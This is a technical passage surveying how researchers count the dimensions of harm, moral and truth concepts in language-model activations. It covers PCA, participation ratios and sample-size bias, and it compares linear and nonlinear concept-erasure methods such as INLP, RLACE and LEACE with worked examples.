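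Researchers apply PCA to three kinds of input, one of which is the activations themselves. The components then describe everything that varies among the texts, including topic, length and style, and the concept may contribute little. In OLMo-2 7B, for example, Reblitz-Richardson clustered activations on moral sentences without using labels. The clusters hardly matched the six moral foundations, with an agreement score of at most 0.032, where 1 is a perfect match. Yet a probe for each foundation could tell its sentences from neutral ones almost perfectly.

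Another input to PCA is a set of difference vectors. Each is the activation on a text with the concept minus the activation on a similar text without it, which cancels much of what the two texts share. The remaining input is a set of directions, such as one probe direction for each kind of harm, in which case the number of components can't exceed the number of probes.

The effective dimension is the smallest number of components that reaches a chosen share $\tau$ of the total variance:

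$$K_\tau = \min\left\{m : \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_m}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots} \ge \tau\right\}.$$

The participation ratio needs no threshold:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}.$$

If $D$ components have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio is $D$. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) points out that adding a component with a tiny variance raises the exact rank by one but barely changes the participation ratio. The paper adds that if the ratio is 10, for example, the ten largest components typically cover 70 to 80% of the variance.

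### Directions with equal cosines

The component variances have a simple formula when every pair in a set of $n$ directions has the same cosine $c$. The pairwise dot products form an $n \times n$ matrix $G$, with 1 on the diagonal and $c$ everywhere else. If the directions are not centred first, the component variances are proportional to the eigenvalues of $G$, which are the factors by which $G$ stretches vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged.

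A vector of $n$ ones is such a vector. Each row of $G$ adds up to $1 + (n-1)c$, so that is its factor. Now take any vector whose entries $x_i$ add up to zero. Row $i$ gives $x_i$ plus $c$ times the sum of all the other entries, and that sum is $-x_i$, so the result is $(1-c)x_i$. There are $n-1$ independent vectors of this kind. The eigenvalues are therefore

$$\lambda_1 = 1 + (n-1)c, \qquad \lambda_2 = \dots = \lambda_n = 1 - c,$$

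and they add up to $n$. The first component points along the average of the directions and has a share of $[1 + (n-1)c]/n$.

For the eleven harms, $n = 11$ and $c = 0.8$, so the first component has a variance of 9 and the other ten have 0.2 each. The first component covers 82% of the total variance, enough to meet an 80% threshold. A 90% threshold takes six components, and a 95% threshold takes nine. The participation ratio is $121/81.4 \approx 1.49$.

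Centring removes the first component, because it lies along the average. The other ten components are unchanged, and each now accounts for 10% of the variance, so nine are needed to reach 90%.

| What goes into the PCA | 80% | 90% | 95% | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven harm directions, not centred | 1 | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Activations, half harmful and half harmless, centred | 5 | 8 | 10 | 2.0 |
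| Eleven harm directions, centred | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

Every number in the table describes the same eleven activations. The uncentred analysis mostly measures how much the kinds of harm have in common, while centring the activations first makes it measure how many ways they differ from one another. Both analyses are reasonable, but only the uncentred one could lead someone to call harm one-dimensional.

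The middle row also depends on the mix of texts. The first component accounts for 69% of the variance when there are equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, but 31% when there are nine harmful texts for every harmless one.

Both measures also depend on the number of categories. Suppose a researcher divides harm into 1,000 kinds instead of eleven, with the same cosine of 0.8 between any two. Without centring, the number of components needed for 90% rises from six to 500, while the participation ratio rises only from 1.49 to 1.56. The participation ratio is therefore better for comparing studies with different lists of harms, as long as neither study centres its directions. If both do, the participation ratio grows with the length of the list, from 10 to 999 in this example.

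### A moral direction in BERT

An early claim that a language model has a single moral direction came from PCA on activations. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) studied BERT in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*. Bolukbasi and colleagues had earlier found a gender direction in word representations by applying PCA to the differences between paired words. Actions don't come in natural moral and immoral pairs, so Schramowski and colleagues applied PCA to the representations themselves. They chose 54 verbs, such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help", put each into question templates such as "Should I lie?", and averaged the results for each verb.

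Schramowski and colleagues named the first component the MoralDirection. It explained 25.64% of the variance, compared with an average of 14.73% for random sets of verbs, so the chosen verbs had an unusually strong first component. But if the first component has a share $s$ of the variance, the participation ratio must lie between $1/s$ and $1/s^2$, which is between 3.9 and 15.2 here. The representations of these verbs therefore varied in several substantial ways, and the researchers concede that a quarter of the variance could seem low.

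They relied more on how well the direction predicted human judgments. Its scores correlated at 0.78 with the answers of 29 participants in Darmstadt and at 0.79 with those of 234 people online. The other leading components did not correlate well with whether an action was acceptable. The direction's scores also varied somewhat with context, from 0.4 for "killing time" to −1.0 for "killing people". Some scores were wrong, such as −0.6 for eating meat, which the online participants rated at 0.8.

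This is good evidence that one direction in BERT can rank actions roughly from good to bad, but much weaker evidence about how many moral distinctions BERT represents. The researchers took their verbs from both ends of an earlier moral ranking and added neutral ones, so good versus bad was likely to be a main difference among the verbs. With random verbs, the first component correlated at most moderately with human judgments. Verbs for actions that are all wrong, but in different ways, could have produced quite different leading components.

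### Fifty-five harms and one component

Shah and colleagues' finding that one component covers 95% of the variance among 55 harm directions is a stronger claim of low dimension. By the formula, it requires an average cosine of at least

$$c = \frac{55 \times 0.95 - 1}{54} \approx 0.95,$$

or an angle of about 18 degrees between typical directions. The figure is approximate because Shah and colleagues don't mention scaling the probes' weights to equal length, and longer weight vectors count for more.

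Shah and colleagues did not centre the directions. If the cosines were all equal, centring would leave 54 equal components, and 52 of them would be needed to reach 95% of the variance. The same probes could therefore support a count of 1 or 52.

The small differences between the probes don't seem to follow the kinds of harm. Shah and colleagues grouped the probe weights into clusters and compared these with the broader categories in their dataset. Agreement averaged 0.0003 over layers, with a highest value of 0.072, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For some of the probes, they also listed the ten words that activated each one most strongly. The lists for weapons at layer 16 and data theft at layer 19 share nine words, including "Halifax", "Fairfield", "spokesman" and "the". These probes had clearly learned something in common, but probably not all of it was harm.

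The contrast set could be responsible. The researchers used ten harmful prompts for each kind of harm, and their harmless baseline was ten prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. If those ten prompts differ from the harmful ones in subject or style, every probe can use that difference.

The eleven harms show how large the effect can be. Suppose the harmless texts also differ from all the harmful ones by a vector of length $g$ that has nothing to do with harm and is at right angles to everything else. Every harm direction, measured as a difference in means, then includes this vector, and the cosine between two of them becomes

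$$\frac{1 + g^2}{1.25 + g^2}.$$

The cosine rises from 0.8 to 0.95 when $g = 1.94$. If the harms had nothing in common, $p$ would be zero and the cosine would be $g^2/(0.25 + g^2)$, which still reaches 0.95 at $g = 2.18$.

Chance also adds to the first component's share of the variance when the contrast set is small. Suppose a study compares 55 random groups of ten prompts with one other random group of ten, all from the same source. Every difference in means then includes the contrast group's sampling error, plus an independent error of the same typical size. The expected cosine between any two differences is about one half, and the first component covers about 51% of the variance even though there is no concept to find. The null baseline for a study with a shared contrast set is therefore nearer 51% than the 2% that 55 unrelated directions would give.

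Reblitz-Richardson measured a similar effect in OLMo-2 1B with six non-moral concepts: sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. When all six probes used the same 40 neutral statements as their contrast, the directions had a mean cosine of 0.53 and the first component accounted for 61% of the variance. When each probe instead used matched counterparts of its concept's sentences, the mean cosine was 0.013, as mentioned earlier, and the first component accounted for 18% of the variance, about the same as for unrelated directions.

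A shared contrast set can make concepts appear to have a common core. But 0.53 is far below 0.95, so Shah and colleagues' harmful prompts probably had more in common than these concepts did, or differed from the Alpaca prompts more systematically. Training 55 probes for harmless topics, such as cooking and sport, against the same Alpaca prompts would help test this. If one component again covered nearly as much of the variance, the result would mostly reflect the Alpaca prompts.

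The study itself also contains evidence of a second dimension. Shah and colleagues removed each original direction and retrained the probes, which then had an average accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the originals. One component covered at least 84% of the variance among the new directions at every layer, which corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.84. The researchers describe this as roughly a single direction at right angles to the original one. Together, the two sets of probes span at least two dimensions, each of which is nearly enough to detect harm on its own. The rank of one describes only a single round of probe training and doesn't cover everything in the activations that distinguishes harmful prompts.

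### Six moral foundations and a maximum of five

In Reblitz-Richardson's August 2026 study of moral foundations, each moral sentence had its own neutral counterpart of similar length, structure and topic, and each of the six probes trained on 32 such pairs. Because the probes did not share a contrast set, the mean cosine of about 0.26 is better evidence of a common moral component than a higher value from a shared set would be.

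With six directions, the formula gives the first component a share of $(1 + 5 \times 0.26)/6 = 38\%$. The measured share was 37.9%, compared with 17.9% for six random directions. Reblitz-Richardson points out that the share is the mean cosine in another form, so its agreement with the formula isn't a second piece of evidence.

The study's effective dimension of five, the maximum after centring, is much less informative, because six random directions also give about five at the same 90% threshold. The count was already five at the start of training, when the model's weights were random and the probes' accuracy was 0.51, no better than chance. It stayed at five as accuracy rose to about 0.97 and the mean cosine rose from 0.06 to a peak of 0.34 before falling slightly, so nothing the model learned about morality affected the count.

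A count of five doesn't rule out collapse, in which all six probes find the same direction, when the cosines are equal, though Reblitz-Richardson says it does. The centred components have equal variance for any cosine below 1, so six directions with a cosine of 0.99 would also need all five. The mean cosine of 0.26 rules out collapse here. The uncentred participation ratio would be more useful than the centred count, since it is about 4.5 for these directions and 6 for unrelated ones.

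The common component may not be specifically moral. Moral violations also tend to be upsetting, so it could reflect a general response to emotional content that appears in all six directions. Only one of the six non-moral concepts, sentiment, involves emotion, so the comparison could not detect a component shared among emotional concepts. Reblitz-Richardson says a control with emotional but non-moral concepts still needs to be run.

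The size of the common component also depends on how the researcher finds the directions. At the first layer, the mean cosine was 0.22 with probes and 0.41 with difference in means, so by the formula the first component's share would be 35% and 51% respectively. The centred count was five with both methods.

Changing the dataset had a larger effect. The study repeated the analysis in OLMo-2 7B with 30 scenarios from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which psychologists had tested on human readers. The count was again five, but the same foundation's directions from the two datasets had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 at layer 12. Directions for different foundations within a dataset were more alike, with a mean cosine of 0.41 in the original data and 0.62 in the vignettes at layer 8. The dataset thus seems to have shaped each direction more than the foundation did, and a PCA of both sets together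 would probably need more than five components.

The six foundations don't cover all moral content either. Reblitz-Richardson trained 15 more probes in the 1B model on dilemmas that set one foundation against another, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a patient's pain. Together, the six foundation directions accounted for about 11% of the squared length of a typical dilemma direction. Reblitz-Richardson attributes most of the remainder to the conflict itself. Some of the remainder is probably narrative style, and some is noise, since each dilemma probe had only 16 training pairs.

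### One, three, five or 385 dimensions

The September 2026 paper on refusal gives several dimension counts for moral content in OLMo-3.

| Count | What goes in | How the count works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Differences between paired texts from one collection | One component stands out from the rest |
| 3 | Three directions, one from each of three collections | Rank |
| 5 | The moral content that probes read | Effective dimension |
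| 385 | Differences between paired texts from all the collections | Effective dimension at 90%, not centred |

The count of one comes from Moral Stories, a collection of short texts about actions. Only one component of the differences between its moral and neutral texts rises above the background, and it accounts for just 7.5% of the variance. If that component is the moral shift shared by all the pairs, the rest of a typical difference is about 3.5 times as long. The count leaves out the other 92.5% of the variance because it looks like the varied content of individual stories.

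The count of three is the rank of the moral subspace that Reblitz-Richardson used in the refusal experiment. Its three directions come from Moral Stories, ETHICS (a dataset of everyday moral judgments) and a collection of fables. The fables direction had a cosine of 0.53 with the direction from all the data together, and the ETHICS direction had a cosine of 0.36. Three directions can't have a rank higher than three, and a fourth collection could well have raised the count to four. Reblitz-Richardson prefers this subspace because it draws on varied material, not because its rank is the true number of moral dimensions.

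The count was five at all 25 training stages the paper examined. Five is the highest count possible for six centred foundation directions, so this result may have the same limitation as the one in the August study. Elsewhere, the paper reports an effective dimension of four for the span of six foundation directions.

The counts of 385 and one come from the same kind of input but use different rules. After the first few components, the variances form a long, nearly flat tail, so reaching 90% of the variance requires hundreds of small components. Reblitz-Richardson rejects the resulting subspace as a measure of morality because directions for refusal, directions for the speaker's persona, and random directions all had 0.7 to 0.8 of their length inside it. A uniformly random direction would have only $\sqrt{385/4096} \approx 0.31$. The random directions in this test therefore probably had the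 same uneven spread as real activations, and the 385 components cover the part of the space where most text varies, whether or not it is about morality.

The August study also ran PCA on difference vectors, one foundation at a time. The first component explained 8 to 11% of the variance, and its cosine with the probe direction was only 0.07 to 0.26. For 32 random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, the first component would explain about 4%, so the differences did share some structure, but apparently not the probe direction. Centring could lower the cosine, because if every pair differs by the same moral shift plus details of its own, the shift is the average difference, which centring subtracts.

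Researchers have no agreed limit for what counts as low-dimensional. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions in Llama-3-8B that carries information about the factual relation a prompt's examples illustrate. That is less than 2% of the model's 4,096 dimensions, but many times more than the counts for harm and moral foundations. The subspace has to distinguish several relations, so a larger number isn't surprising. A claim that a value concept is low-dimensional means little unless it states the number of dimensions and how the researcher obtained it.

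### Too few texts

A small sample makes activations look lower-dimensional than they are. After centring, 20 texts can have at most 19 components, however many dimensions the model uses. The bias doesn't end when the number of texts passes the true dimension. For $P$ texts and $Q$ entries per activation, Chun and colleagues derive the approximation

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}.$$

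The formula assumes that $P$, $Q$ and the true participation ratio are large and that the activations have similar lengths. If the true ratio is 100 and each activation has 4,096 entries, the estimate is about 33 with 50 texts and about 82 with 500.

The cause is easiest to see without centring. The participation ratio then equals

$$\frac{\left(\text{average of } \|x_i\|^2\right)^2}{\text{average of } (x_i \cdot x_j)^2},$$

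where the lower average runs over all pairs of texts, including each text paired with itself. A text overlaps completely with itself, so these pairs make the denominator too large. They are one pair in $P$, which is negligible for thousands of texts but not for a few dozen. Chun and colleagues' correction leaves them out, along with similar repetitions in the terms that centring adds. For the eleven harms it raises the participation ratio from 1.49 to 1.56, which is the limit $1/c^2$ for an unlimited number of kinds.

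In a test on artificial data with 50 true dimensions, the corrected estimate was close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. Chun and colleagues also used Llama 3's activations on 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was far too low at every layer, though it still rose towards the middle layers and then fell. The corrected estimate changed little with sample size and showed differences between layers that did not appear in the usual estimate.

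This bias favours findings of low dimension, and studies of value concepts often have only a few dozen examples per category. The correction applies only to the participation ratio, so it can't correct a count of components at a 90% threshold. It also assumes that the texts are a random sample of those of interest, but a list of 55 harms or six foundations is not a random sample.

Independent errors in the probe directions raise the uncentred count, while an error that the directions share because they use the same contrast set lowers it.

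### Which token the activation comes from

The same texts can also give different counts at different tokens. In the refusal paper, Reblitz-Richardson computed the participation ratio of OLMo-3's activations on 240 texts. It was 62.8 at the last token of the text itself, 40.4 when the activations were averaged over the whole text, and 14.7 at the final formatting token, just before the model's reply. Applying the sample-size part of Chun and colleagues' formula raises these values to roughly 85, 49 and 16, so the small sample had made the differences look smaller.

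The low value at the final token doesn't result from having only 240 texts. As a null baseline, Reblitz-Richardson shuffled each entry of the activations independently across the texts, which keeps every entry's variance but destroys the correlations between entries. This raised the participation ratio about 15-fold, to roughly 220, close to the maximum of 239. Three other models also had low values at this token, between about 9 and 13. These numbers describe everything that varies among the texts at that point in the model, so they don't give the dimension of harm or morality.

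The number of dimensions in which activations vary affects how researchers should interpret overlaps with a moral subspace. If activations vary equally in $D$ dimensions, a random direction among them has about $\sqrt{k/D}$ of its length inside any subspace of $k$ of those dimensions. For a three-dimensional moral subspace, this fraction is about 0.03 when $D$ is 4,096 and 0.45 when $D$ is 14.7, so a projection of 0.4 would be striking in the first case but ordinary in the second.

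Reblitz-Richardson tested three known moral directions at OLMo-3's final token by projecting each onto the subspace spanned by the other two. The projections were 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions with a realistic spread. The test therefore could not distinguish moral directions from random ones at that position, so a low projection for refusal would not have shown that refusal is unrelated to morality. Reblitz-Richardson considers any position with a participation ratio below 30 unsuitable for this kind of test.

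A few unusually large entries can also distort the count. In Qwen2.5-7B, one entry of the activation accounted for 59% of the total variance, and in Llama-3.1-8B one accounted for 32%, compared with 1.4% for the largest in OLMo-3. An entry with 59% of the variance keeps the participation ratio below $1/0.59^2 \approx 2.9$, regardless of the other entries. The paper's values of 33 and 42 for Qwen's text tokens far exceed this limit, so they must come from rescaled activations or from a sample in which that entry varied less.

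To deal with such entries, Reblitz-Richardson divides every entry by its standard deviation, giving them all equal variance. This prevents a single entry from dominating, but it also gives more weight to entries that hardly vary. At the final token, with the same texts, rescaling raised the participation ratio from 14.7 to 20.3 in OLMo-3 and from 8.6 to 13.5 in Qwen.

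## How many dimensions must be removed to erase a concept

Unlike PCA, erasure starts from a label, such as whether a text is harmful, and needs no variance threshold. The number of dimensions to remove still ranges from one to several hundred for the same concept in the same model, depending on which classifiers have to fail and how the researcher picks the dimensions.

### When a classifier has failed

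A classifier can do fairly well without using the activation. If 54% of texts are harmful, for example, it can give every text a 54% chance of being harmful. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) uses this constant guess as its baseline. Activations "guard" a label against a class of classifiers if no classifier in the class has a lower average loss than the best constant guess.

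Most work on erasure considers linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of the activation's entries. A small neural network can also use nonlinear combinations of entries, so it can recover labels that no linear classifier can. The erasure rank is therefore defined for a particular class of classifiers, as the smallest number of dimensions whose removal prevents every classifier in that class from recovering the label. If an algorithm succeeds by removing 100 dimensions, the rank is at most 100 and may be lower.

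### Three algorithms

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, in *Null It Out* (2020). It begins by training a linear probe, whose weights form a vector $w$. It then replaces each activation $x$ with

$$x - \frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w,$$

which has a projection of zero onto $w$. A new probe trained on the edited activations can usually still predict the label, so the algorithm removes that probe's direction too, and repeats until a new probe does no better than guessing. With two classes, each round removes one dimension.

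Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, fix the number of dimensions $k$ in advance. Their method, RLACE, is a game between a classifier with weights $\theta$ and a projection $P$ that removes $k$ dimensions:

$$\min_\theta \max_P \sum_n \ell(y_n,\ \theta \cdot P x_n).$$

RLACE trains the classifier to lower the loss $\ell$ on the labels $y_n$ and the projection $P$ to raise it. The average of two projections is usually not a projection, which makes it hard to search for the best $P$, so RLACE also allows weighted averages of projections. It alternates between adjusting the classifier slightly to lower the loss and adjusting $P$ slightly to raise it, moving $P$ back to the nearest allowed matrix each time. In the RLACE experiments, the final matrix was close to a true projection.

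The third method, LEACE, needs no training, because it calculates the edit from averages and covariances. It subtracts the overall average $\mu$ and rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. In this rescaled space, it finds the part of each activation that lies in the span of the differences between class averages. It then undoes the rescaling and subtracts that part from the original activation. With two classes, the whole calculation reduces to

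$$r(x) = x - \frac{w\cdot(x-\mu)}{w\cdot\delta}\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference in means and $w$ contains the weights of a probe that minimises squared error. LEACE thus uses the probe's weights to decide how far to move an activation, but moves it along the difference in means. INLP would move it along $w$. Among all linear edits that guard the label against linear classifiers, LEACE changes the activations least, in average squared distance.

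### Gender in BERT

Researchers have compared these methods most often on gender. The usual dataset contains short biographies, each labeled with a binary gender and one of 28 professions, and the activations come from BERT. Ravfogel and colleagues first reduced the activations to 300 dimensions with PCA. They then measured how well linear classifiers could predict gender, and how well the edited activations still predicted profession.

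| Method | Dimensions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| RLACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |

RLACE erased gender by removing one dimension, while INLP had to remove about 100. Gender counts as erased when it can be predicted no better than by always guessing the more common gender, which is right 53.5% of the time. LEACE also reduced gender accuracy to chance by removing one dimension, and profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 78.1%.

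The pattern was the same for GloVe, an older set of word vectors. RLACE needed to remove only one dimension, while INLP had not brought accuracy down to chance after removing 20. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection that removes the difference in means. The single projection removed gender information about as well and changed the similarities between other words less. Most of INLP's other effects appeared after it had removed the gender information, so they probably came from the loss of unrelated dimensions.

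RLACE showed that many directions can carry traces of a label even when removing one well-chosen direction eliminates every linear trace. In the INLP experiments, many probes at right angles to one another could each predict gender, which had led to the hypothesis that gender takes many directions to represent. The RLACE result shows that this conclusion does not follow from the probes' success.

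### Four texts in a plane

For example, suppose activations have two entries. Two harmful texts are at $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, and two harmless texts are at $(-3, -1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. The second entry is 1 for every harmful text and −1 for every harmless one, so a probe that minimises squared error puts all its weight on that entry, giving $w = (0, 1)$, and makes no errors. The class averages are $(2, 1)$ and $(-2, -1)$, so the difference in means points along $(2, 1)$.

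| Text | Original | Without the probe's direction | Without the difference in means | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (0.2, −0.4) | (1, 0) |
| Harmful | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (−0.2, 0.4) | (−1, 0) |
| Harmless | (−3, −1) | (−3, 0) | (−0.2, 0.4) | (−1, 0) |
| Harmless | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (0.2, −0.4) | (1, 0) |

Removing the probe's direction leaves the first entry, which is still positive for harmful texts and negative for harmless ones, so a new probe separates them perfectly. INLP would then remove that direction too, bringing the count to two and leaving nothing of the activations. Removing the difference in means instead makes each harmful text's activations identical to those of a harmless text, so no classifier of any kind can tell the two classes apart.

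The first entry was informative, but the probe gave it no weight because it varies within each class, which makes it noisier than the second. In general, a probe's weight vector depends on both the difference in means and the noise, and removing its direction eliminates the difference in means only when the two vectors are parallel. This is one reason the retrained probes for 55 kinds of harm could still work after Shah and colleagues removed the original probes' directions.

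LEACE moves the texts onto the same line as the first round of INLP does, but in a different direction. It also preserves the variation within each class better than simply projecting out the difference in means. The two harmful texts start 2 apart and remain 2 apart after LEACE, but are only 0.9 apart after the simple projection.

### Why two classes never need more than one dimension

Belrose and colleagues proved that if every class has the same average activation, no linear classifier can use the activations to predict the label better than a constant guess, and that the converse also holds. The result applies to any convex loss, meaning one where the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average of the losses. Squared error and the usual loss for logistic regression are convex.

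Suppose first that the class averages are equal, and that we replace each text's activation with the average for its class. Since a linear classifier's output for that average equals its average output for the class, and the loss is convex, the classifier's average loss can't go up. Every text now has the same activation, so the classifier makes the same guess for all of them. Some constant guess is therefore at least as good as the original classifier.

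For the other half of the proof, suppose that no linear classifier beats the best constant guess, which gives each class $i$ its frequency $p_i$. If we begin to give class $i$ some weights, the logistic loss changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_i - z_i)\,x\big] = p_i\big(\mathbb{E}[x] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid i]\big),$$

where $z_i$ is 1 for texts in class $i$ and 0 for others. If this vector were not zero, a small step in the opposite direction would lower the loss and beat the constant guess. The average of class $i$ must therefore equal the overall average.

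A label with $k$ classes has $k$ differences between a class average and the overall average. Weighted by class frequency, these differences add up to zero, so any one of them can be computed from the others and together they span at most $k-1$ dimensions. Removing that span makes all the class averages equal, while removing fewer dimensions leaves at least two of them different. The erasure rank against linear classifiers is therefore the number of dimensions these differences span, which is at most one for a yes-or-no label.

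Belrose and colleagues also tried erasing a label with 18 classes, the part of speech of each word in BERT's input. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a probe could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common class.

### One dimension for harm, eleven for its kinds

In the family of eleven harms, the harmless texts are at the origin. If the kinds are equally common, the average harmful activation is

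$$m = p + \tfrac{1}{11}(q_1 + \dots + q_{11}).$$

Removing the direction of $m$ makes the harmful and harmless averages equal, so the yes-or-no label has an erasure rank of 1. A label with twelve classes, one for each of the eleven kinds of harm and one for harmless text, has an erasure rank of 11, because none of the eleven averages $p + q_i$ is a linear combination of the others.

The rank would still be 1 if there were a thousand kinds of harm, or if $p$ were zero and the kinds had nothing in common, because two averages can only differ by a single vector. An erasure rank of 1 for "harmful or harmless" therefore gives no information about how complex the model's concept of harm is. The rank of 11 is more informative because it could have been lower if some kinds had coincided, but the researcher's list of categories still sets the maximum.

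Removing $m$ does not affect the distinctions between kinds. Each harmful activation loses exactly $m$ and keeps $q_i$ minus the average of all eleven. Any two kinds are still 0.71 apart, and a probe can still separate fraud from threats perfectly.

The theorem also concerns a classifier's loss, not its accuracy. After the edit, each harmful text is 0.48 from the harmless ones, in one of eleven directions. Fraud has a projection of −0.48 onto the direction exactly opposite to its own, while harmless text has 0 and the other ten kinds of harm have 0.05. A threshold of 0.02 therefore separates every harmless text from ten of the eleven harms, and is right 95% of the time if half the texts are harmless. Logistic regression will not find this threshold, because fraud is so far on the wrong side that the total loss is no better than that of a constant guess. Noise would easily hide a gap of 0.05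 in a real model, but the example is a reason to be careful about claiming that a linear classifier can't recover erased information.

### Truth and correct answers

The theorem changes how we should read some results on truth. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) examines whether five language models represent the correctness of an answer. It measures detection by AUC, the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one. Before erasure, the AUC was between 0.77 and 0.94. After RLACE removed one direction, it was between 0.48 and 0.51, or about chance, in every model. After 32 rounds of INLP instead, it was still between 0.58 and 0.75.

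The paper takes both results as support for a low-dimensional representation of correctness. But removing a single direction is enough to erase any two-class label from the data used to fit the eraser, even a label for whether the answer has an even number of letters. The RLACE result therefore shows that the erasure worked and carried over to the evaluation data, but not that correctness is simpler than other concepts. If anything, the slow decline under INLP suggests that traces of correctness are spread over many directions, although the example of four texts in a plane shows that a simple concept can leave such traces too.

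Changing how a concept is labeled can change its erasure rank. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) labels statements as true, false or neither, and uses a separate probe for each class. If truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one axis, the directions for "is true" and "is false" would have a cosine of −1. The average cosine across 16 models was closer to zero, so the two directions span a plane. With three classes, the erasure rank can be as high as two, whereas using only true and false statements would give a rank of one for the same models.

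### Classifiers that are not linear

After $m$ is removed, the harmless texts are at the centre of the eleven kinds of harmful text, so a classifier that measures distance from the centre can still identify every harmful text. To defeat this classifier, an edit has to move all eleven kinds onto the harmless point, and a projection must remove 11 dimensions to do this. Erasing the same yes-or-no label therefore takes 1 dimension against linear classifiers and 11 against classifiers in general.

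Real activations also retain nonlinear information. After RLACE removed one dimension from GloVe embeddings, two nonlinear classifiers, including a network with one hidden layer, still predicted gender with more than 90% accuracy.

One response is to erase the concept linearly in a larger space. A kernel is a similarity measure that implicitly adds new entries to each vector, such as products of the original entries, so that a linear classifier in the larger space is nonlinear in the original one. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) used RLACE to remove one direction in such spaces, then trained a network to map the results back to the original space.

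Kernel erasure protected fairly well against a classifier with the same kernel. With polynomial kernels, for instance, accuracy at predicting gender fell to 59% on average. But a classifier using a polynomial kernel with different settings recovered gender 98% of the time, and a network with one hidden layer did so 97% of the time, whichever kernel the eraser had used. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that kernel erasure stops only linear classifiers within the chosen space. The one direction removed is again in a space that the researcher selected, and here it does not correspond to one dimension of the activations.

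Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, use density matching, which has a stricter goal: to find a projection that gives every class the same distribution of activations, not just the same average. Their method first applies a version of LEACE, then adjusts the projection to reduce a measure of the distance between the distributions while keeping as many dimensions as the researcher specifies.

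BERT's activations on the biographies have 768 dimensions. A neural network predicted gender with 55.9% accuracy when the method kept 150 of them and 54.1% when it kept 50, while guessing gives 53.5%. Getting close to chance thus meant removing 618 or 718 dimensions, whereas removing one was enough for linear classifiers. Profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5% with 150 dimensions kept and to 54.1% with 50.

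Predicting gender became steadily harder as the method kept fewer dimensions, so these numbers don't give a sharp erasure rank for gender. The count depends on how much remaining accuracy the researcher tolerates, much as a count of principal components depends on the variance threshold. Saillenfest and Lemberger say that no single rank is best for every purpose. Their method could also have missed a smaller set of dimensions that would have worked.

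### Damage to other information

A projection can only delete dimensions, so it also removes any other information they carry. Nonlinear edits can rearrange the activations instead. Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, does this in many small steps, each of which reduces the statistical dependence between the activations and the concept while trying to preserve other information. They tested each erasure method with several nonlinear classifiers and reported the highest accuracy. Obliviator reduced this accuracy to chance, while the best of the earlier methods they compared left it 8 to 14 percentage points above chance.

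*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses a different kind of autoencoder from the sparse ones. The encoder turns an activation into an erased version, and the decoder reconstructs the original from that version and the concept label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the erased version can leave it out, and a penalty discourages including it. The erased version must still contain everything else for the reconstruction to be accurate.

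With gender accuracy in BERT at about 56%, this method kept profession accuracy at about 74%. Obliviator kept profession accuracy at 56%, or 61% when it could use the profession labels. Density matching reduced profession accuracy to 65.5% at a similar level of gender accuracy. Most of that loss therefore came from deleting dimensions, and it does not show that gender and profession are inseparable. The newer methods also have no erasure rank, because they don't remove a set number of dimensions.

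The damage also depends on the model. In DeepSeek-LLM-7B, which is larger and newer than BERT, the autoencoder kept profession accuracy at 76% with gender accuracy at about 57%. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator also did less damage in more capable models. They suggest that the trade-off reflects the associations a particular model has learned, not necessarily a real-world link between gender and profession.

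Few tests of this kind have used safety labels so far. *MANCE* (2026) covers 13 families of language models and includes a label for whether a chatbot's response is safe. To check for damage, it tests whether the edited activations still show which of two responses people found more helpful. Simai and colleagues trained their autoencoder on toxicity labels in Qwen2.5-7B, mainly to make the model's output less toxic.

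Toxicity probably cannot be erased completely without damaging other information in the activation. The guarantee that Simai and colleagues prove requires everything else in the activation to be statistically independent of the concept. But some topics attract more abuse than others, so a text's topic is evidence of whether it is toxic. Removing all such evidence must therefore remove some information about the topic.

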